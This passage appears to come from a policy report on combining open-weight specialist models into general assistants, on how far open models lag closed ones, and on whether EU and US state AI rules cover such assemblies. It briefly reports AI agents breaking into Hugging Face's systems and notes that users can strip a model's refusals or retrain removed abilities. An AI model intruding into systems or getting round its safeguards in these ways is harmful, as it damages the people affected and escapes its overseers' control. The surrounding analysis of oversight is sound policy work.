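The coding specialist kept practically all of the general model's knowledge, scoring 0.15 points lower on average across these four tests and the original MMLU. Qwen3-VL shows that a large model can learn a new skill and lose little, though it isn't a narrow model and it did lose four points on GPQA.

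The extra training also helped outside programming. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, Qwen3-Coder-Next solved 83.1% of the problems, against 69.6% for Qwen3-Next. Its gain on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, was smaller (58.9% against 51.8%), and on EvalPlus, a set of short coding problems, it scored lower than Qwen3-Next (86.6% against 89.0%).

The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) describes how Google adapted two versions of its open model Gemma 3, with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters, for medicine. To preserve the general abilities of the smaller one, which reads images, Google gave medical images only 10% of the weight in one long stage of training and used Gemma's original training mixture for the rest. MedGemma improved on its base models by 15.5% to 18.1% at classifying findings in chest X-rays from sources it hadn't trained on. Google also tested the medical models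 on three general exams and concluded that they had kept the base models' general capabilities.

That is the developer's own judgement, and it may not rule out a loss of a few points. The base models started at a substantial level, though. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the 27-billion-parameter base scores 67.5% on MMLU-Pro and 75.1% on Global MMLU-Lite, which tests general knowledge in many languages. The 4-billion-parameter base scores 43.6% and 54.5%.

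A system built from this tier could combine Qwen3-Coder-Next, MedGemma and specialists in other fields. The coding model could be the controller. It has broad knowledge, and its developers trained it to do long tasks with tools and to write instructions that software can read. In the Qwen Team's own test of five instruction formats, it followed the formats 92.7% of the time on average, compared with 85.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the X-ray request, it could plan the work and draw the chart, while MedGemma interpreted the report. Either model could probably attempt the whole request alone.

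A combined system gets its breadth from its members' base models, which are already general. Combining the narrow models adds depth in fields such as medicine and code. The Qwen Team trained four separate experts, for web pages, everyday use of coding tools, short programming questions and software repair, and then trained one model to reproduce the strengths of all four so that users wouldn't need a router.

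Some adapted specialists do not stay general, including FlexOlmo's code specialist and BAR's mathematics-only expert. Whether a specialist stays general seems to depend largely on how much general material developers mix into the further training. They have a good reason to include it, because the Qwen Team warns that relying heavily on artificial training examples makes a model less varied and harder to adapt to other tasks. A tier that admits adapted specialists will therefore tend to fill with general models that have one extra strength.

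Some adapted models can't converse. MedSigLIP, the image component of MedGemma, is adapted from a general image model, and Google gave medical images just 2% of the weight when it trained the model further. MedSigLIP classifies and retrieves medical images but doesn't write text. A rule based only on a model's origin would exclude it along with Qwen3-Coder-Next.

### General models kept small

A government could instead let people publish any model below a certain size. Every model in the resulting pool could plan, answer and judge to some degree, so the combined system would be as broad as its members. Its advantage over its strongest member would be the few points that routing or repeated answers can add, which would take more computing.

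The Avengers' router reached 70.0% on MMLU-Pro using the twenty small models in LLMRouterBench, which together have about 140 billion parameters. Qwen3-Next, a single network with 80 billion parameters, scores 80.9%. The comparison is rough because Qwen3-Next is newer than the twenty models and its developers ran their own test. Still, a larger network seems to gain abilities that a pool of small networks doesn't get by adding members. Within the Gemma 3 family, going from 4 to 12 billion parameters raises the MMLU-Pro score by 17 points, and going from 12 to 27 billion adds another seven. A limit on the size of individual models would therefore also limit what combinations of them can do.

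A size limit on open models would allow more capable models every year, because small models keep improving. Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters scores 60.6% on MMLU-Pro, while the previous generation's 27-billion-parameter model scored 56.9%. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) reports that a new base model beat a much larger predecessor on eight of 14 tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models of a year or less before (*Open-weight models*). If that still holds, limiting open models to that size would delay public access to the best models' capabilities by up to about a year but would not prevent it.

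Regulators would also have to decide whether to count total or active parameters. Qwen3-Coder-Next is a mixture of experts with 80 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for each token. Under a limit on active parameters, it would count as smaller than the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, although its MMLU-Pro score is nearly twice as high.

### How far open models lag behind closed ones

People can already download strong general models, so a combination of narrow models matters only for what it adds to them. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its capability index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

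The best open model is about three months behind closed models, according to a newer estimate. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an Artificial Analysis index whose scores are comparable over time. For each open model, he found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337 points, a score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

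Other measurements give longer lags, especially in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares the open model GLM-5.3 with earlier closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, lagged by four to seven months in cybersecurity. In tests by CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI models, GLM-5.2's overall abilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was about six months older.

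Public benchmarks may also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compares public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Doubling Raschka's 93 days would give about six months, close to the government estimates. The post also cautions that outside companies sometimes run open models badly, which could make the gap on private benchmarks look larger than it is.

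The lag may also widen. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimated lag of up to nine months for Chinese models, many of which are open. It cites tighter US rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies and stronger defences against distillation, which is training a model on another model's outputs.

The LLMRouterBench results suggested that combining large open models could make up part of the lag on some tests. Combining them helps little, however, on questions that every model in the pool gets wrong. Single-purpose models such as AlphaFold can add more in the fields they cover.

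Adapted specialists would matter most if a government stopped the release of new general models. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and without a better open model the lag would reach 458 days by December 2027. But a coding or medical specialist made from a 2027 base model could include most of that year's general progress, as Qwen3-Coder-Next kept the knowledge of Qwen3-Next. Companies might not release such specialists, since publishing one gives away much of the base model they want to protect. If they did, the public would still get up-to-date general models in the form of specialists.

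People disagree about whether that would be a bad outcome. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before the fixes reached users, for about $1,000 each. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

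### Keeping controllers out of the tier

A government that wants to prevent people from combining narrow models into general-purpose systems could release the specialist models openly and withhold any model able to direct them, the reverse of Leventov's plan. This approach makes sense only for single-purpose models, because adapted specialists can direct one another.

Microsoft researchers tried something similar with a single system, their chatbot DialoGPT. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) recounts that they worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users couldn't use the model as published, but anyone who found replacement code online could use all of it. A missing controller would be as easy to replace, because capable ones are already public.

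The government could still stop new controllers from appearing, and the public ones would become outdated. That might not weaken assemblies much, since the workers' strength mattered more than the controller's in Kim and colleagues' web research tests.

The ban would greatly hinder research because it would have to cover even small general models, and most of the experiments with trained controllers and joined specialists described earlier began with one. It would also hurt small companies. If only a few companies could run controllers, they would choose which specialists received any work, which is the kind of concentration that Quirke and colleagues want orchestration to prevent.

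### Testing specialists for breadth

Regulators could also test what a specialist can still do outside its field. One possible measure of the general ability it has kept is

r = (s − g) / (b − g),

where s is the specialist's score on a broad exam, b is its base model's score and g is the score from guessing. With g at about 10% on MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-Coder-Next has r = (80.5 − 10) / (80.9 − 10) ≈ 0.99. A rule that required r below 0.5 would reject it.

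A relative measure treats weak and strong models alike, so it would also reject a small specialist that started with little general knowledge but lost none of it. An absolute limit avoids this. For example, a 50% ceiling on MMLU-Pro would admit the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and exclude the 12-billion-parameter version. Running the exam takes little compute, which matters when developers publish thousands of specialists.

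A low score doesn't prove that the ability is gone, because a developer could train a medical model to refuse other questions, and a user could remove the refusal. Shevlane points out that anyone with the weights can also retrain a model to learn something its developer deliberately left out. A serious test would therefore have to include an attempt to restore the missing abilities with a stated amount of data and computing, which would cost far more than an exam.

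The test would also miss any breadth that comes from combining models. Ten specialists could each fail it outside their own subjects and still cover ten subjects together, if someone added a controller.

The main drawback of a strict tier for open research is worse specialists. To qualify, developers would leave out the general material that Google mixed in for MedGemma and that BAR's experts needed. Progress in neighbouring fields, such as Qwen3-Coder-Next's gains in mathematics, would also count against them. A less capable medical model that can't follow an ordinary conversation may not be worth publishing. Supporters of a strict tier could reply that specialists have to give up these abilities to be really narrow, and that hospitals could still use broader models through a company's servers.

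### Controlling the assembled service

The remaining option is to leave the parts open and put conditions on whoever offers the combined system to the public. According to Shevlane, a company that keeps a system on its own servers can require users to log in, restrict how they use it, monitor requests and withdraw an ability that turns out to be harmful. Laboratories that make DNA to order similarly screen what customers ask for. The operator of a combined system could also check the controller's plan, which shows how the separate requests fit together.

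None of these controls would apply to a person who connects downloaded models on a private machine. People who want to misuse an assembly have the most reason to work that way, so the controls would mostly cover people who use commercial services. That is still most users, because the largest open models need hardware that few people own.

This option harms open research the least, as long as the duties fall on the operator. If they fell on the makers of the component models, they could end open release. Nobel and colleagues cite a California bill, vetoed in 2024, that would have required developers to keep monitoring their models after release. The developer of an open model can't do that, because it can't update the copies people have downloaded or stop people from misusing them. The maker of a translation model would be in the same position if it had to answer for every assembly that included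 the model.

A stricter version would allow general assistants only as hosted services. Shevlane suggests companies could let academics run approved experiments on a hosted model without seeing its weights. He acknowledges the worry that this concentrates power in AI companies, and replies that governments or other bodies could decide who gets access. Researchers could then study how an assistant behaves, but they would need the operator's permission for experiments like FlexOlmo, which add parts to a network.

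Hospitals would also lose the option of running a general model on their own computers instead of sending patients' records to the operator of a hosted assistant. Nobel and colleagues report that one such open model, Llama 3.1, matched leading closed models at suggesting possible diagnoses for complex cases from a Boston teaching hospital.

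## Do rules written for single models cover a system made of many?

A government that wants to put conditions on an assembled assistant needs a law that covers such systems. The main AI laws in Europe and the United States are written around single models, which they classify largely by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train them. Twenty small models can together exceed the amount of training compute at which a single model faces extra duties.

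### The European Union's definitions

The European Union's AI Act distinguishes models from systems. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, describes a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A general-purpose AI system is "based on a general-purpose AI model" and can serve a variety of purposes. Under *Recital 100*, an explanatory note in the Act reproduced by DATUREX, the system must get this breadth from a general-purpose model inside it.

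These definitions leave a gap for a system made entirely of narrow models. If ten such models and some ordinary software together handled a wide range of tasks, no part of the system would be a general-purpose model. Read literally, the Act would treat the whole as an ordinary AI system.

The gap matters little as long as the controller is a broadly trained language model, because the threshold for counting as general-purpose is low. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. One of their examples is an unnamed language model with 600 million parameters, whose training took about 1.3 × 10^23 operations. Trinity's coordinator, one of the smallest controllers described earlier, started from a model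 of that size. So even a system with a tiny controller may well contain a general-purpose model in the legal sense.

Training compute is only a first indication of whether a model is general-purpose. A model that took 10^24 operations to train but can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, and neither is one that only plays chess or models the weather. The Commission counts code as text, so a specialized coding model that has kept its base model's general knowledge would probably be general-purpose. The guidelines don't bind the courts, and the Commission expects to judge unusual cases one by one.

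Makers of general-purpose models must document them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" and poses a systemic risk, meaning one that could affect public health, safety or society on a large scale. Its maker must also notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The maker can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but must supply the evidence.

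### Adding up twenty specialists

Suppose twenty specialists each took 8 × 10^23 operations to train. For a standard language model, the guidelines estimate training compute as

C ≈ 6 · P · D,

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in training. A model with 10 billion parameters that trained on about 13 trillion tokens would reach 8 × 10^23. That is eight times the general-purpose line and 8% of the systemic-risk line. Together the twenty took 1.6 × 10^25, which is above the systemic-risk line.

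Whether anyone has to add up the models' training compute depends on how a developer combines the models. An annex to the guidelines counts the compute used to train any weights that a developer merges into a model, whether by averaging them or by building existing weights into a new network. It has no such rule for separate models that exchange text. It also excludes the compute used to train the "parent" model in distillation.

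In the third row below, the twenty specialists share a base model that took 7 × 10^23 operations to train, and each specialist then received another 1 × 10^23 operations of training.

| How the developer combines the twenty | What counts towards 10^25 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models behind a router or controller | Each model's own training | 8 × 10^23 each |
| Twenty models trained from scratch, weights merged into one | All twenty training runs | 1.6 × 10^25 |
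| Twenty models made from one base, weights merged into one | The base once, plus twenty rounds of further training | 2.7 × 10^24 |
| One new model that learns from the twenty models' outputs | The new model's training, and the work of generating any unpublished examples | Depends on the new model |

Only the second arrangement exceeds the threshold, and it is the least likely to work. In the Branch-Train-Merge experiments, averaging models with no shared training produced a useless model. A simple sum can also mislead, because the 1.6 × 10^25 in the third row counts the shared base twenty times.

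Under its guidelines, the Commission treats everything that a maker develops from one large training run as the same model. A company that trained a base model and made all twenty specialists from it might therefore have one model, whose compute includes every specialist's further training. If each specialist had received 8 × 10^23 operations on top of the base, the total would pass 10^25. The guidelines don't cover parallel versions, so this reading is uncertain, and it wouldn't apply to specialists from unrelated makers.

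The Commission can also designate a single model below the 10^25 threshold as a systemic risk. The criteria in the European Commission's *Recital 111* include the model's autonomy and "the tools it has access to". The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, says that some less advanced models may pose systemic risks through "scaffolding", the software that surrounds a model. If other models count as tools, the Commission could designate a controller because of the models it can call.

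Regulating the system through its controller would put the duties on the controller's maker, who may have published it as an ordinary small language model years before somebody connected it to twenty specialist models. Article 52 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission update the designation criteria, so it could add one about combinations of models. But the law would still classify models one at a time.

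### Who counts as the provider

Most duties under the Act fall on a "provider", the person or organisation that develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, whether for payment or free. Each of the twenty makers is therefore the provider of its own model, if that model is general-purpose. A company that downloads the twenty models, adds a controller and sells the result is the provider of a system, but merely using the models does not make it their provider.

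A company can become a provider of a general-purpose model by modifying existing models. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold at further training that uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. In the example with a shared base, each specialist's further training used one-seventh of the base's compute. None of the twenty specialist makers would therefore be a provider of a general-purpose model, and a provider's duties would stay with the maker of the base. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold.

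An assembler can also take on a provider's duties without changing a model. If the model's maker has clearly excluded the EU market and the assembler builds the model into a product it sells there, the assembler counts as the model's provider.

When several organisations develop one model together, the group's coordinator is usually the provider under the EU AI Act, but unrelated makers have no coordinator. Someone who connects downloaded models at home is also hard to classify, because the Act's definition of a "deployer" (a user with duties) excludes personal non-professional activity, while its definition of a provider can include people who put a system into service for their "own use".

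The assembler's duties as a system provider depend mainly on what the system is for. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes the rules after a July 2026 amendment. Since August, providers have had to tell users when they are dealing with an AI system and mark synthetic content. Rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, start in December 2027. If a general assistant isn't meant for those uses, its assembler mostly has to tell users that they are dealing with an AI. These duties don't include testing the assistant for the severe risks that a model's maker must look for when training uses more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

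Supervision is divided the same way. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission's AI Office oversees general-purpose models and any system built by the same company as its underlying model. National authorities oversee most other systems. A national authority would therefore usually oversee a system that combines other companies' models, while the AI Office would oversee the models themselves. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model makers in late August 2026.

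### California and New York

American state laws set a higher threshold. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers "frontier models", meaning broadly trained, adaptable models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. New York's RAISE Act, which was amended to bring it close to California's law, uses the same threshold and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

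California's count adds up the compute used at each stage of one model's history, not the compute of different models that work together. Even if it combined them, the twenty specialists would reach only 16% of the 10^26 threshold, and it would take 125 to reach it. Many would also fall outside the definition of a foundation model, which requires broad training data and general output.

In both states, the heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must also have trained a frontier model, so a large firm that assembled a general assistant from small models would not be covered. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions, which gives the state a regular occasion to consider such systems.

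### Testing a model with its tools

Evaluators know that a model's abilities depend on what surrounds it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent as a language model, a "harness" that turns its output into actions, and a scaffold that supplies tools or memory. METR, an organisation that tests advanced models, measures the length of software tasks that such agents can complete by themselves, so its results describe the model together with the software around it. In the 2025 edition of its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets rules for testing dangerous abilities, OpenAI likewise aims to find out what a determined attacker could get from a model with good scaffolding.

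Europe's main guide to such testing is a voluntary code. Experts drafted its safety chapter, which appears in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). According to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign the code agree to assess at least four kinds of risk: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They also agree to consider a model's capabilities, its propensities (what it tends to do) and its affordances (what its surroundings let it do). Access to another model is an affordance, so a company that follows the code has a reason to test its model with others attached.

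A company can test the combinations it knows about. OpenAI, for example, could test a model together with its own smaller models and search tools, because it builds all of them. But it can't foresee every specialist model that a stranger might connect, and models that evaluators judge safe one at a time can still be harmful in combination.

The code also covers few of the relevant companies. The European Commission says the safety chapter is relevant only to the small number of providers whose models pose systemic risks. In the worked example, none of the twenty makers would be one of these providers.

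Even if all twenty companies signed the code, its rules on internal responsibility would not fit a system that combines their models. The code's eighth commitment requires a provider to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and checking independently that the arrangement works. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses how a provider should divide them among its own staff and management bodies. The twenty companies could each assign all four and still leave nobody responsible for what their models do together.

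### Frontier capability "without the risk of export controls"

The idea that a system of many models can avoid rules aimed at single models already appears in marketing. When Sakana AI launched Fugu, it promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". The company cited recent export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos, as proof that access to a model can disappear overnight. It argued that Fugu's models are interchangeable, so if one supplier cuts off access, the controller sends the work to the others.

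Using several suppliers is a reasonable defence against losing one. Suppose each of three suppliers independently has a 10% chance of cutting off access in a given year. A customer who depends on one supplier has a 10% chance of losing service, while the chance of losing all three is 0.1³, or 0.1%.

A single export-control decision in Washington could restrict all three closed models that Sakana AI named in Fugu's launch pool, because they came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which are all American. The customer's risk would then be about the same as with one supplier. The controller could still send work to the remaining models, but they would be weaker, and Sakana AI published no scores for such a pool. Fugu's customers also depend on Sakana AI itself, which weakens the promise of freedom from any single vendor.

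The "frontier capability" part of the claim is also doubtful, because Fable 5 scored well above the original Fugu-Ultra on SWE-Bench Pro. Sakana AI's launch post contains no legal argument that a service matching a restricted model would itself stay unrestricted. A government that restricts models because of what they can do might well restrict a system that combines models for the same reason.

More of the claim would hold for a pool of open-weight models on the customer's own machines, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. Controls could still block newer versions or the chips needed to run the models. The launch results don't include a test of such a pool.

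### Testing the whole system

One remedy is to test and regulate the whole system instead of its parts. Reid and colleagues sort multi-agent systems into three tiers by how much governance the agents share, which helps to decide who could do that testing and regulation.

- Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent, as when an insurer runs its own chain of agents to process claims.
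- Under federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment, such as a marketplace, and agree on rules.
- In open environments, agents meet over public infrastructure and no central authority governs them.

A company that downloads twenty open specialists and runs them on its own servers is in the first tier, even though twenty others made the models, because it can test the whole system and change any part. Fugu is harder to place, because Sakana AI controls the instructions and the software while other companies control the models and can alter them. Later tiers move control away from the organisation that deployed an agent, towards shared rules and public infrastructure. Reid and colleagues also list testing of multi-agent systems among the remaining research gaps.

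The number of possible systems makes advance testing difficult. A builder can choose a pool of five models from a list of twenty in 15,504 ways, before choosing a controller or writing any instructions. Operators also change their pools, as Microsoft did with Copilot's router, and each change could make earlier test results outdated.

A public evaluator could reduce the work by keeping a standard pool of strong open models with a good controller, adding each new specialist to it, and measuring how much the system improves at dangerous tasks. This would show what a release adds to what people can already build, which a test of the specialist alone can't. The results would depend on the quality of the standard controller, and a new controller might draw out abilities the test missed. The tests would also need funding, which the maker of a small specialist may not be able to provide. Whole-system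 testing works best for hosted products with one operator.

### Rules for companies

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating the companies that develop the most advanced AI and relying less on the properties of each model. Its sample rule would cover anyone who spends more than $1 billion in a calendar year on research and development of broadly capable AI. A covered company would answer for its activities as a whole, including how it guards secrets, vets staff and uses models internally.

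Rules based on training compute raise the question of whether hundreds of small models running in parallel are less dangerous than one large model merely because each took less compute to train. OpenAI's o1-mini almost certainly fell below the 10^26-operation threshold proposed in a vetoed California bill, yet it beat many larger models at mathematics and coding. A model's performance also improves when it has more computing time to work on an answer, which training compute doesn't measure.

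Supporters of regulating AI companies rather than individual models compare these companies with banks. Regulators can approve each drug because its maker's later actions don't normally make it riskier once it has left the factory. They supervise banks because a bank's failure can turn a safe financial product into a risky one overnight. A system made of many models resembles the bank's product, since its operator can swap a model or rewrite the controller's instructions at any time. Regulating only companies that spend above a threshold also leaves small firms alone, and legislators can keep a spending threshold up to date more easily than a technical definition.

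This approach would work well for a large company that trains a family of models and combines them, as OpenAI did when it launched GPT-5 with a router. It would do little about a system assembled from other people's open models. A controller like the Conductor is cheap to build, so an assembler could stay far below $1 billion. The makers of the twenty specialists might all be below it too. A maker of strictly narrow models could spend several billion and still not be covered, because the sample rule counts only research aimed at a wide range of intellectual tasks. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave narrow systems out of their proposal and don't claim that company-based rules should be the only kind.

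The proposal covers the companies most likely to make the strongest component models, which is valuable if those models set the limits of what a combined system can do. It relies on others to handle what happens after the models are public.

### Duties on whoever operates the controller

The operator, the person or company that runs the controller and can see its whole plan, could be responsible for the system as a whole. A law could require the operator of a widely used assistant to test it before launch, keep records of the controller's plans and report serious incidents. The EU's category of system provider already covers the right party, so the main change would be to apply these duties to general-purpose systems as well as to high-risk uses and the largest models.

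Ball and Ramakrishnan criticize rules on the use of AI. They discuss a Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments from many businesses that use AI in consequential decisions. Under the bill, a firm that advertised a job on social media might have had to assess the platform's algorithm. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that such duties discourage firms from adopting AI, and that users can seldom detect a dangerous tendency that a model acquired in training.

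The first objection is weaker against operators than against ordinary users, because the company selling an assistant chose all of its parts, while a hospital that subscribes to it chose none. A threshold based on the number of users could also exempt small projects.

The second objection is stronger, particularly for open models. The AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on them, but exempts free and open-source models that don't pose a systemic risk. An operator who builds an assistant from twenty such models may therefore have to run it without knowing how they were trained or tested. Removing the exemption would help operators but would add work for the volunteers and small laboratories who publish many of the models, and some might stop publishing.

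Operator duties, like the conditions on hosted services discussed earlier, would also miss people who run an assembly on their own machines.
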